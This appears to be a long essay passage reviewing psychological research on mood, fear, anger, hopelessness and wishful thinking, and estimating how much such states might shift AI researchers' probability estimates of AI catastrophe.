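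Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore doubted that a good mood affects judgment by bringing happy memories to mind. As they recall in *Mood as Information* (2003), life simply felt better to them on good days, without such memories. They proposed the theory of mood as information, in which people judge many things by asking themselves how they feel about them, and easily mistake the mood they are already in for a reaction to the thing they are judging.

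The two theories predict different results when a person realises where her mood came from. By Schwarz and Clore's account, if she learns that she is low because it has rained for a week, she no longer has reason to treat the mood as a sign about floods or her life, and its influence should disappear. By Bower's account, the low mood has already brought gloomy memories to mind, and knowing its cause won't make her forget them.

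The mood-as-information theory also implies that vague moods should distort judgement more than emotions with an obvious object. An angry person usually knows what he is angry about, so Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into a general irritability that he no longer connects with anything. By the same logic, a recent and painful divorce might distort an AI forecaster's estimates less than a bad mood whose cause he has forgotten.

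A low mood could also affect how carefully people think. According to Schwarz and Clore (2007), feelings influence how people process information as well as how they evaluate things. In their theory, feeling bad signals that something is wrong, which makes people go through the details instead of trusting a quick impression. A forecaster who examined the case for AI catastrophe more closely would raise her estimate if the arguments held up and lower it if they didn't, so the theory doesn't predict that a low mood will raise estimates. But in at least one experiment, which used recordings of brain activity, people with negative incidental emotions detected risks quickly and automatically and overestimated them, while those with positive emotions judged risks more precisely (*The Influencing Mechanism of Incidental Emotions on Risk Perception*).

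### Blaming the room and blaming the weather

To test their theory against Bower's, Schwarz and Clore needed to give people a false explanation for how they felt. They brought students to a small, dark, soundproofed room in Clore's laboratory for what they called a study of memory for sound. They told some students that the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed, told others that it had made people elated, and gave the rest no warning. While waiting for a supposed memory test, each student described a happy or sad event from their life in detail and then answered questions about how satisfied they were with life as a whole.

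Students who had described a sad event were less satisfied with their lives, but this effect largely went away if they could blame the room for their mood. Bower's theory doesn't easily explain that result, because these students had just spent a long time on a sad memory and it was fresh in their minds. Being able to blame the room made no such difference to students in a happy mood. Schwarz and Clore had expected something like this because they thought people look for the cause of a bad mood more than a good one.

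In their other experiment, an interviewer phoned students in Illinois on sunny or rainy spring days, pretending to call from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students reported being less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, which reported both experiments, became one of the most cited articles in social psychology. But the experiments were small, with 61 participants in the first and 84 in the second. Each had six groups, so there were ten to fourteen people per group.

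The effects were also suspiciously large. In *Rain & Happiness* (2015), the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn calculated that rain had lowered the students' life satisfaction by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. That is more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married and people who had lost a spouse in the past year.

Later researchers failed to find the weather effect in much larger samples. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey and found practically no effect. Lucas and Lawless found none in a sample of nearly a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. However, *How weather conditions affect well-being*, a review, cites a German survey by Kämpfer and Mutz in which people were more satisfied on sunny days. Still, a difference that appears in some large surveys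 and not in others must be far smaller than 1.7 points.

Schwarz objected that his study was about people mistaking the source of their mood, and that the large surveys never measured mood. Simonsohn partly agrees. He thinks the evidence is overwhelmingly against an effect of weather on reported life satisfaction, but says this doesn't refute the idea that people use their mood as information, since weather may hardly affect mood.

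Direct tests of mood have also produced much smaller effects than the original studies. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Lucas (2018), who helped produce the results, summarises them in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*. Most of the nine studies found no significant effect. Combined, they found a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) between people in good and bad moods, compared with 1 to 2.5 in the earlier studies.

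Lucas gives a good reason why those earlier figures could not have been right. An induction changes a person's mood, and the mood then changes the judgement, so the overall effect has to be smaller than either step. If an induction lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation drop in mood lowers life satisfaction by 0.3, the induction will lower life satisfaction by 0.3. Yet the older literature reported effects on judgement at least as large as the effects that inductions typically have on mood itself.

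Such figures got into print because the earlier studies were small, averaging eleven people per group. An experiment of that size will usually miss any effect below about 0.9 standard deviations. Journals wanted to publish the experiments that found an effect, and those were the ones in which chance had made it look enormous. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 700 people per group. Showing that an explanation removes an effect of that size, as blaming the room for the mood seemed to, takes about 5,600 people in total in a four-group experiment. So the most interesting finding, that people stop relying on a mood once they know its source, has much weaker support than one would expect for such a famous result. Schwarz and Clore cite several similar findings for specific emotions, but these come from the same era of small experiments.

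### How large the effect on risk estimates is

Judging life satisfaction is different from estimating risk, and people know much more about their own lives than about leukaemia statistics. The meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues is more directly relevant. It covers 136 results from 9,544 participants, with an overall correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution. That figure combines experiments with surveys of anxious people, and risk estimates with choices between gambles. For estimates of likelihood, the average correlation was 0.17 across individual results and 0.22 across independent samples. For experiments of all kinds, it was 0.15 or 0.16.

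A correlation of 0.16 means that the induction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers. Equivalently, frightened participants differ from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. If researchers' estimates of AI catastrophe centre on 5% with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, about two thirds of them lie between 0.7% and 28%. This assumed spread fits reasonably well with the AI Impacts survey, in which 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. A shift of a third of a standard deviation would then add about 0.65 to the log-odds, raising an estimate of 5% to roughly 9%. If the effect is as small as in the life-satisfaction replications, 5% would rise to a little under 7%.

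The higher figure is not trivial, but it is no larger than the difference that question wording made in the AI Impacts survey. Neither figure is nearly large enough to explain the most pessimistic estimates. Moving someone's estimate from 5% to 50% would take an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is the size that the early life-satisfaction studies reported and the replications did not find.

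Both conversions are rough and probably overstate the effect of mood. They assume that a mood shifts experts' estimates by the same fraction of a standard deviation as students'. But much of the disagreement among AI researchers comes from long-standing differences of worldview, which increase the standard deviation without making anyone more sensitive to mood. Wake and colleagues also drew on published studies, and psychologists have often left failed experiments unpublished. In the neighbouring field of moral judgement, *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies of whether feeling disgusted makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. It found a slight effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared after correction for publication bias.

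Individual experiments since Johnson and Tversky's have had mixed results. *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* reports that sad people found a set of cues less pleasant, and that people who found the cues less pleasant were more inclined to take an ambiguous one as a sign of punishment. This roughly fits the idea that people use their mood as information. In *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, participants chose differently between gambles for real money after hearing happy music, as if they weighted the probability of winning differently. Participants were told the odds, so the experiment tested how people use a probability, not how they estimate one.

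By contrast, the first study in *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain* used films to put people in a good or bad mood before they judged avalanche risk. The films changed participants' reported moods, but not their judgement of the risk or the attention they paid to signs of danger.

A bad mood can even make a judgement more favourable, because people sometimes judge things by contrast. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which participants sat in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their housing, presumably because it was nicer than the room. The direction in which a mood shifts an estimate may therefore depend on whether the person compares what they are judging with the source of the mood.

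An unrelated bad mood, at least a fearful one, probably raises risk estimates a little on average when people are unsure of the answer. The effect varies a lot between studies, and nobody has worked out why. It also depends on the emotion, since anger and fear can affect risk judgements differently even though both are unpleasant.

### From students to AI researchers

An AI researcher who has spent ten years giving her probability of catastrophe at conferences, in surveys and in conversation differs from a student guessing at deaths from leukaemia in several ways that should make her less sensitive to mood.

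Familiarity has the best evidence behind it. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, experimenters induced good and bad moods and then asked people about their working conditions, health and personality. The inductions changed people's moods but hardly changed their answers. The few exceptions included job satisfaction and having "too much to do", and some of these may be flukes because there were so many questions. Eid and Diener, whose study Lucas describes, followed people for three months without inducing moods and found that their moods fluctuated considerably while their life satisfaction stayed steady. Neither study compared familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, so neither shows that familiarity was the reason. Familiarity with a question also differs from familiarity with its subject. Even experienced AI researchers have never experienced an AI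 catastrophe, whereas people have direct experience of their jobs.

Schimmack and Oishi found that asking people about one part of their lives just before asking about life as a whole makes little difference to the second answer. They explain that people think of important things like health and relationships anyway, so a reminder adds nothing. By the same reasoning, a bad mood would do little to remind an alignment researcher of the arguments for catastrophe, because she thinks about them every day. This extension of their finding is plausible, but studies of life satisfaction can't confirm it.

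Remembering an earlier estimate should also reduce the effect of mood. Mood as information applies to judgements people form on the spot, and someone who has said "10%" thirty times can repeat it instead. Experimenters could test this by inducing moods in people who had and hadn't given an estimate before, but the existing evidence includes no such test for AI. Repeating an estimate would only protect it from later moods. If someone was miserable when she first settled on 10%, the repeated figure would still include whatever her misery added.

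Written reasoning is another untested safeguard, and it could backfire. Colleagues can check a written argument, and none would accept "I feel awful today" as a step in it. But if a researcher breaks the question into parts, her mood can affect her estimate of each one. In the earlier example of five steps with a 50% chance each, a bad mood that adds just 0.3 to the log-odds of every step doubles the overall figure from 3% to 6%. This raises the log-odds of the final answer by 0.7, more than twice the shift the mood would have caused in a single overall guess.

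Expertise might protect against mood, or it might only make people better at defending what they already feel. Few mood experiments test experts on their own subject. The closest evidence comes from financial analysts, who, unlike AI researchers, find out fairly soon whether they were right.

That lack of feedback is a reason to expect a larger effect in AI forecasting. An analyst whose gloomy forecasts keep turning out wrong can learn to distrust them, but someone estimating the chance of extinction gets no such correction. This argument, too, has not been tested directly.

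Lotteries with unknown odds partly test whether a lack of base rates makes mood matter more, because they resemble questions with no past cases. Masters and colleagues found that mood had a stronger effect on such a lottery than on one with known odds. The figures in Wake and colleagues' meta-analysis are less clear. Averaged across independent samples, fear had more effect on choices with unknown odds (0.26) than on choices with known odds (0.16), but averaged across individual results, the effects were about the same (0.18 and 0.19). The comparison with AI is also limited, because AI researchers have arguments and partial evidence to work from, whereas a person can't work out the proportion of blue discs in a bag by reasoning.

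Even a sizeable effect may be easy to remove if it comes from a momentary state of mind. The economist Angus Deaton found in Gallup's American polling data that people reported moderately lower life satisfaction after answering questions about politics. The effect was real and the sample was very large, but the effect disappeared when interviewers asked one question about the respondent's own life in between. A researcher who spends an afternoon on her estimate turns her attention to other things many times.

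Moods induced in the laboratory differ from the ones critics attribute to AI forecasters mainly in how long they last. An induced mood lasts minutes, and if AI researchers' moods are that brief, they add noise to risk estimates rather than bias. Critics who call a forecaster depressed usually mean a state that has lasted for months or years. Experimenters can't ethically induce such a state, so the evidence comes from comparing people who already differ. In Wake and colleagues' data, the correlation between anxiety and caution was about twice as strong in studies of people with anxiety disorders (0.33) as in studies of ordinary variation in anxiety (0.16). Lasting distress may therefore affect judgment more than a briefly induced mood does, but these studies didn't assign people to be anxious, so seeing more danger in the world may be what made some of them anxious.

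## How fear, anger and hopelessness differ in their effects

Critics who blame a forecaster's emotions for a high estimate may not distinguish between fear, anger and depression. The early experiments gave them little reason to do so. Johnson and Tversky's sad stories raised estimates for every cause of death, which suggested that any unpleasant feeling would do the same. Later work studied the unpleasant emotions separately and found that some may raise estimates while others lower them.

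### Certainty and control

Lerner and Keltner (2000) proposed the appraisal-tendency framework in *Beyond valence*. An appraisal is a quick judgment about a situation, such as whether it is clear what is happening and whether anyone can change it. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate remembered emotional experiences on six such dimensions, and each emotion had its own profile. Frightened people feel unsure what will happen and think circumstances will decide it. Angry people feel sure about what happened, hold someone else responsible and see events as under human control.

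According to the framework, people carry these appraisals over to unrelated matters. A man furious about a parking ticket will then see other things as predictable and controllable too. Since people tend to judge a danger as greater when it seems unknown or beyond their control, fear should raise perceived risk and anger should lower it.

Lerner and Keltner expected emotions to stop carrying over into unrelated judgements under some conditions. In one experiment they describe, anger about a crime made people more punitive in unrelated cases, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment. In another, anger had less effect on people who expected to justify their judgements to others. AI researchers often have to defend their estimates in public, which may protect them somewhat from this bias.

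To test the framework, Lerner and Keltner measured how prone 97 California students were to fear and to anger, then gave them Johnson and Tversky's questionnaire about annual deaths from causes such as strokes and floods. Students more prone to fear gave higher estimates, and those more prone to anger gave lower ones. The reported statistics correspond to correlations of about 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger when the other emotion is held constant. This adjustment matters because students prone to one emotion tended to be prone to the other. Without it, the same statistics imply correlations of only about 0.16 and −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 97.

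The two researchers followed this with *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), which reported three studies of people's usual emotions, with 75, 601 and 118 participants, and a fourth that induced emotions. In one study, participants chose between a safe and a risky programme for fighting a disease. Fearful people tended to choose the safe programme and angry people the risky one. In others, people compared their own chances of good and bad events with those of their peers. Angry people were optimistic about their futures, and their answers were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The fourth study found the same pattern after inducing fear and anger, which is better evidence that the emotions caused it than a link with people's usual emotions.

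Fearful and angry people differed much less when it was clear how likely and how controllable an event was. Both are very uncertain for an AI catastrophe, so on this theory fear and anger should matter most for questions of this kind.

### A mixed replication

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the three studies of usual emotions with 780 Americans online, after noticing that some of the original results fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their results supported the framework for optimism overall, for positive events and for ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for the choice between safe and risky programmes. An AI catastrophe is both ambiguous and negative, so it's unclear from the replication whether the framework applies to one.

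The replication also tested hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, involves little certainty or control. If those appraisals drive risk judgements, hopeful people should be rather pessimistic about ambiguous events. The framework failed this test, because hopeful people were among the most optimistic overall, with a correlation of 0.48 between hope and optimism. Chambers (2024) recommended the replication after peer review in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, a title that fairly describes the results.

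In the draft that Lu and colleagues submitted for review, angrier people were slightly less optimistic than others, with a correlation of −0.15. This is because angry people also tend to be fearful, and fear went with much lower optimism (−0.39). With fear held constant, anger has a small positive coefficient of about 0.09. The calming effect of anger on perceived risk therefore appears only when comparing people who are equally afraid. If a reader knows only that a forecaster is angry, the best guess is that she is a little more pessimistic than average.

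### The experiment after September 11

The best-known test of the framework outside the laboratory took place in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. Jennifer Lerner and three colleagues surveyed 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, chosen to represent the country, and reported the main results in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003).

In the survey described in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), researchers randomly assigned each person to a fear, anger or sadness group. The fear group wrote about what made them most afraid about the attacks, then saw a picture and heard a recording about anthrax and bioterrorism. The anger group wrote about what made them angry and saw people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The sadness group saw a pregnant woman whose husband had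 died in the World Trade Center. Everyone then estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, of eight events in the next twelve months, both for themselves and for the average American.

Fear raised risk estimates and anger lowered them. The same pattern appeared among people who were already fearful or angry, and it extended to routine risks such as catching flu. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion statistically accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

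In most mood experiments, the feelings are unrelated to the questions, but in this one the feelings and most of the questions were about terrorism. That makes the experiment closer to the case of AI researchers who fear AI, but it also makes the result for fear harder to interpret, because a warning about anthrax both causes fear and gives information about terrorism. Information explains the result for anger less well, since footage of people celebrating an attack is, if anything, a reason to expect more attacks, yet people who saw it gave lower estimates.

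Part of the effect of fear could also be people correctly predicting their own behaviour. Only one of the five terrorism items, being hurt in an attack, was about what terrorists would do. The others were having trouble sleeping because of terrorism, travelling less than usual, screening mail for suspicious items and taking antibiotics for anthrax. Someone who is afraid and predicts that she will sleep badly is probably right. Behaviour of this kind doesn't affect the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

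Unlike most work on AI catastrophe, this study asked about a risk whose outcome became known. On average, people gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year, and the average American 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). For the 20% to be right, terrorism would have had to affect about 57 million Americans. Even the angry group's estimates were much too high. Anger therefore made people more accurate and fear made them less accurate, but only because nearly everyone overestimated the risk.

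Anger also affected which policies people wanted. Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* reports that angry people were more optimistic and more likely to favour aggressive policies. If AI researchers respond the same way, an angry researcher could demand harsh rules for AI companies while giving a lower probability of catastrophe than a frightened colleague who wants milder ones.

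### Taking risks and estimating them

The meta-analysis of fear by Wake and colleagues covered both risk taking and risk estimation. In studies of risk taking, people might choose between a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $20. In studies of risk estimation, they might say how likely thieves are to break into an unlocked car, or how unpleasant that would be. People can turn down the gamble without misjudging the odds, just as someone with a phobia of flying can avoid planes while knowing they are safe. So evidence that anxious investors avoid shares doesn't show that they overestimate the chance of a market crash.

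The average correlations with fear were similar, 0.19 for taking risks and 0.17 for estimating them, but the results varied much less between studies for estimating risks (standard deviation 0.12) than for taking them (0.27). When people chose between gambles for real money, the correlation ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, so in some studies frightened people took more risks. Small differences in the task can change the result. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) cites an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez in which angry people gambled more than frightened ones. But Wake and colleagues list the same research among the exceptions, because the frightened participants took more risk when the outcome depended on another person rather than on a lottery.

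Anxiety may be even less related to the risks people say they take. Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024), in *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, combined ten samples that had answered a standard questionnaire about everyday risks and found a correlation of only −0.04 between anxiety and reported risk-taking.

In the meta-analysis, groups that differed more in how afraid they said they were did not differ reliably more in caution (the correlation was 0.11 across 53 results). A critic therefore can't assume that a terrified AI forecaster is further off than a slightly nervous one. If anger lowers perceived risk, as the appraisal-tendency framework holds, experiments that compared frightened people with angry people should have found larger differences than those that compared them with people in a neutral state. They found smaller ones, averaging 0.13 compared with 0.25, although the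 gap between these figures could be due to chance.

The evidence that anger lowers risk estimates is much weaker than the evidence that fear raises them. The evidence for anger's effect depends heavily on the September 11 experiment and on statistical adjustment for fear.

### Hopelessness

A hopeless person feels certain about what is coming and believes nobody can change it. A frightened person, by contrast, is unsure what will happen, and an angry person sees the outcome as under human control. Hopelessness also differs from ordinary sadness, since a person can be very sad about something that has happened without having a firm view of the future.

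The psychologist Susan Andersen studied this certainty in *The Inevitability of Future Suffering* (1990) and called it depressive predictive certainty. Someone who has it might regard being turned down for a job as settled, not just likely. Andersen found that depressed people were unusually sure that bad events would happen to them and that good ones would not. In 1992 she, Lisa Spielman and John Bargh timed people as they made predictions about the future, and gave some of them a second mental task at the same time. The second task slowed the other participants but not the depressed ones, which suggests that the depressed participants had their answers ready.

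These predictions mostly concerned people's own lives, and someone who is sure she will never be happy may have no view about humanity's future. Andersen also thought that certainty about future suffering helps cause depression, so a researcher's hopelessness might result from her estimate rather than cause it. A separate dispute concerns whether depressed people's predictions are less accurate than other people's.

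Still, Andersen's work suggests that critics often pick the wrong emotion. Fear requires some doubt about the outcome, so it is an odd explanation for an estimate of 99%. Hopelessness would fit that estimate better, but it doesn't fit the estimates of "at least 10%" that drew so much attention in September 2026, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction thinks that humanity will probably survive.

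### What each state would do to an AI estimate

Applying these findings to AI means considering both the estimate and the range around it. A researcher who estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe may add that anything from 5 to 50% would be reasonable, which shows how unsure she is.

| State | Sense of certainty | Sense of control | Predicted estimate | Predicted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Low | Low | Higher | Wide |
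| Anger at AI companies | High | High | Lower, unless blame raises it | Narrow |
| Hopelessness | High | Low | Close to 100% | Narrow |

All of these predictions are extrapolations from studies of floods, terrorism and personal misfortune. None of the studies described here tested them on AI estimates. The row for hopelessness is the most speculative because it combines Andersen's findings with a framework that Lerner and Keltner developed for other emotions.

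Anger is the hardest case because it also makes people look for someone to blame. In another part of the September 11 research, *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that people offered more causes for the attacks when the researchers had made them angry than when they had made them sad. DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000) propose a rival to the appraisal-tendency framework in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*. They argue that an emotion makes events of the matching kind seem more likely. On that account, an angry researcher would expect more infuriating behaviour from AI companies, such as hiding bad test results, and so might raise her estimate of catastrophe.

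Suppose a researcher, when calm, gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe and thinks anything from 3% to 30% would be reasonable. She gets 10% by assuming a 50% chance that AI companies will cut corners on safety, with a 16% chance of catastrophe if they do and 4% if they don't. Then she learns that one company has skipped an important test. For simplicity, suppose this news wouldn't have changed her estimate if she had stayed calm, because she already expected such things.

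If the news frightens her, she wonders what else has gone wrong unnoticed. In the rough conversion from the mood experiments, fear added 0.65 to the log-odds, which would raise her estimate from 10% to 18%. She might also widen her range to 3 to 50%, because the future now feels less predictable.

If the news makes her angry, she thinks about the executives who made the decision. She might put the chance that companies cut corners at 80%, which on its own raises her estimate to about 14%. But if anger also convinces her that regulators can bring these people into line, she might halve both of her conditional risks, to 8% and 2%. Her overall estimate would then be about 7%, lower than when she was calm. Anger can therefore raise or lower her estimate, depending on whether blame or the sense of control has the stronger effect.

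If the news leaves her hopeless, the skipped test looks like one more step towards an inevitable catastrophe. She might say 90% and find it hard to imagine any figure below 80%. An increase fits Andersen's findings, but this one is much larger than any effect described so far. Going from 10% to 90% means adding 4.4 to the log-odds, nearly seven times the estimated effect of fear. The largest comparable figure is the correlation of 0.33 between anxiety disorders and caution. By the same rough conversion, that is a shift of 1.4, which would take the researcher from 10% to about 31%. If hopelessness has an effect of similar size, somebody who says 90% in despair would say about 69% without the despair.

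## How distress can lower an estimate: denial and wishful thinking

A researcher who finds AI frightening may respond by deciding that the danger is small. She might judge catastrophe unlikely partly because she wants it to be, which is wishful thinking. She might avoid reading anything that could alarm her. Or she might hear a warning, see nothing she can do about it, and dismiss it to stop feeling afraid. People loosely call all of these denial. They depend on the judgement bringing relief, whereas a bad mood with an unrelated cause can bias an estimate without doing so.

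### What people gain from a hopeful belief

Economists usually assume that people do best with accurate beliefs, because these lead to better decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, pointed out that people also feel better today if they expect a good future. In their model, people balance this pleasure against the harm from the mistakes that optimism causes. They do this unconsciously, so they don't know that their beliefs are biased.

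The model implies that nearly everyone will be a little too optimistic. In a simplified version, if someone underestimates a danger by an amount *b*, her comfort grows in proportion to *b*, but the harm from her mistakes grows with the square of *b*. A small underestimate therefore brings her more comfort than harm, because an accurate estimate would lead her to the best available choice, and a slightly different choice is nearly as good.

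net benefit = *ab* − *cb*²

If *a* is 1 and *c* is 5, an error *b* of one percentage point brings twenty times as much comfort as harm. The net benefit is greatest when *b* = *a*/(2*c*), or ten percentage points. If errors were ten times as harmful, it would be greatest at one point.

Most people can do so little about AI that a mistaken estimate does them almost no harm, so under this theory they should be very optimistic. The head of an AI company should be less optimistic, because their decisions depend on the estimate. But the theory includes only harm to the person who holds the belief, and most of the harm from an executive's mistake would fall on other people. Brunnermeier and Parker also describe an older model, by George Akerlof and William Dickens, that fits AI companies well. In that model, workers choose a hazardous industry, play down the hazards to feel less afraid, and may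 then fail to invest in safety.

### The threat of a shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people that tested whether anxiety about a bad outcome makes people judge it less likely.

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam sat at a screen with one wrist connected to a device that gave electric shocks. A striped pattern flashed for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt meant a one in three chance of a shock within about eight seconds. The experimenters had adjusted the shock until each participant rated it 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. The answers had no effect on the shocks, and participants could win money for judging accurately, so they had an incentive to report what they saw.

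Participants correctly identified the safe tilt 72.3% of the time and the dangerous tilt 68.6% of the time. The dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so a habit of answering "left" can't explain the gap. The later experiments took place online and used the threat of losing money.

| Participants | Threat | Task | Fall in accuracy when the pattern was the threatening one (percentage points) |
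|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one pattern | 4 |
| 221 | Losing money | Tilt of one pattern | 17 |
| 426 | Losing money | Overall tilt of eight patterns in a row | 4 |
| 407 | Losing money | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 8 |
| 300 | Losing money | Tilt of one pattern | 14 |

In the last experiment, another 300 people could gain money instead of losing it. They showed no wishful thinking and were about five points worse at spotting the pattern that earned them money.

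The threat made people worse at recognising threatening patterns and better at recognising safe ones, with little change in their overall accuracy. When nothing was at stake, their accuracy fell between the two. If fear had simply made them answer more randomly, they should have done clearly better overall without the threat. A hopeful AI forecaster will likewise be closer to the truth than a neutral one if the danger is small, and further from it if the danger is large.

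Ambiguity strengthened the effect in all four experiments that tested this. In the shock experiment, the gap was two to three points for easy and medium patterns and about eight for the hardest. This matters for AI because the evidence is extremely ambiguous.

Paying people more for accuracy mostly didn't help. Engelmann and colleagues raised the reward as much as 200-fold, from 5p to £10. Participants took longer and said they concentrated harder, but in the first three experiments they were just as wishful. Higher rewards helped some people in the dot task, where they had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Those who sometimes counted became less wishful when the reward was higher, and those who always counted showed no reliable wishful thinking. Larger losses made people more anxious without making them reliably more wishful.

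These results fit poorly with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory that people give up comforting beliefs when mistakes become more harmful. People seem instead to lean toward what they want to be true as far as the evidence allows. If so, high stakes would do little to protect AI forecasters from wishful thinking unless the stakes led them to find better evidence.

The second experiment, which found the largest effect, allows a rough conversion to log-odds. With the higher reward on offer, participants got 71.2% of answers right when they had no money to lose, and 60.3% when the pattern meant a possible loss. This fall of 0.49 in log-odds would lower an AI catastrophe estimate from 10% to about 6%. It is somewhat smaller than the 0.65 by which induced fear might raise an estimate, according to an equally rough conversion from the mood experiments. But a share of right answers isn't a stated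 probability. Participants in the shock experiment did state probabilities, and on average they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous tilt at 48.6%, barely below the true figure of 50%.

Fear can raise estimates in mood experiments and lower them here because only here could people feel better by believing the outcome would be good. No belief about floods would have made a sad story less sad for Johnson and Tversky's students, but believing in the safe tilt made the next eight seconds easier. An AI researcher's dread could raise her estimate, while her wish to be rid of it could lower the same estimate. A critic who knows only that she is afraid can't tell which effect is larger.

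### Experiments in which desire made little difference

Earlier experimenters had mostly given people something to hope for, and many found no wishful thinking. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1993), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, asked people how likely they were to draw a particular colour at random from a grid or a jar of beads. The answers were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. Participants who read about two firms competing for a contract didn't give better odds to the more appealing firm, although a prize tied to one contestant's victory had a slight effect. A prize for a large weekly move in the Dow Jones share index didn't make people think such a move more likely.

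Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments and found that the effect of desire depended on what people were asked. When people had to predict whether something would happen, desire had a strong influence. In one early study, children drew from packs in which one card in ten was a picture card. Almost half expected a picture card when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one. Across twelve samples of adults, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. But when people stated how likely an outcome was in a game of chance, desire made no difference on average (0.01 standard deviations). In more realistic contests it made a small difference (0.20 standard deviations), but that average comes from only five experiments, and their results varied widely.

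*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* suggests that the gap arises because people are often realistic about how likely something is, but guess toward the outcome they want when they have to make a prediction that feels arbitrary.

Wishful thinking may affect AI catastrophe estimates more than it affected the probability estimates of participants in experiments. Those participants could calculate the odds: if half the cards in a deck are marked, the chance of drawing one is 50%. AI forecasters have no such calculation to rely on. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people keep their hopes in check when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong, but events can hardly correct an estimate of extinction. Someone who calls their number a gut feeling, as Hinton does, is closer to making an arbitrary guess than to calculating odds.

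If researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, as assumed earlier, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations would lower an estimate of 5% to 3.4%. This may overstate the effect, because most of the experiments compared people who wanted an outcome with people who wanted the opposite. For AI, the comparison is between a forecaster who wants to avoid catastrophe and one who doesn't care either way.

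Expertise might not protect people from wishful thinking. Massey and colleagues (2011) suggested that experience may help people tell likely events from unlikely ones without reducing their optimism, since knowing more also gives them more material to justify a hopeful prediction.

### Bracing for the worst

Wanting something badly can also make people more pessimistic about it. A student waiting for exam results may tell herself that she has failed, so that a bad mark will hurt less. Engelmann and colleagues measured this habit, known as defensive pessimism, with a questionnaire that included statements such as "I often start out expecting the worst". Participants who agreed more tended to show less wishful thinking, although the link was statistically reliable only after the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions difficult. Some participants consistently leaned towards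 the threatening answer, but on average wishful thinking was stronger.

Bracing for extinction makes less sense than bracing for an exam result, because nobody would be left to feel disappointed. A forecaster could still brace for permanent disempowerment, or for years of watching a catastrophe approach.

Caring about an outcome can also make people more or less optimistic just by changing what they pay attention to. Krizan and Windschitl ran a trivia contest in which participants earned more if their teammate won. Participants were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones. One explanation is that they thought about how their teammate would cope with a hard category, such as baroque music, and forgot that the opponent would find it just as hard. Someone who cares a great deal about AI safety might similarly dwell on the weaknesses of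 current safety methods and give little thought to the obstacles a hostile AI would face.

### When there is nothing to be done

The communication scholar Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, a theory used in research on public-health warnings, describes when fear turns into denial. A person who hears a warning and believes that the danger is serious and could affect her then considers whether any protective action would work and whether she could carry it out. Witte (1995) writes in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* that people try to control either the danger or their fear. A smoker who thinks she can quit may control the danger by quitting. According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, people who see no way to reduce a risk deny it or distance themselves from it emotionally.

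*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), a review of such warnings, broadly supports the theory. Frightening messages changed behaviour most when they came with an effective remedy, and provoked the most defensive reactions when they didn't. But strong warnings generally left people thinking the danger was severe and that they were vulnerable to it. Fear therefore seems to lead some people to denial in some circumstances, but not usually.

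Warnings about AI extinction often come without a remedy that an ordinary reader, or even an ordinary engineer, could apply. If Witte's theory is right, they should produce a lot of denial. Hubinger is at least one exception, since he gives a high estimate even though he thinks Anthropic has no remedy yet. But his job is to work on the problem, which may make him feel able to do something about it.

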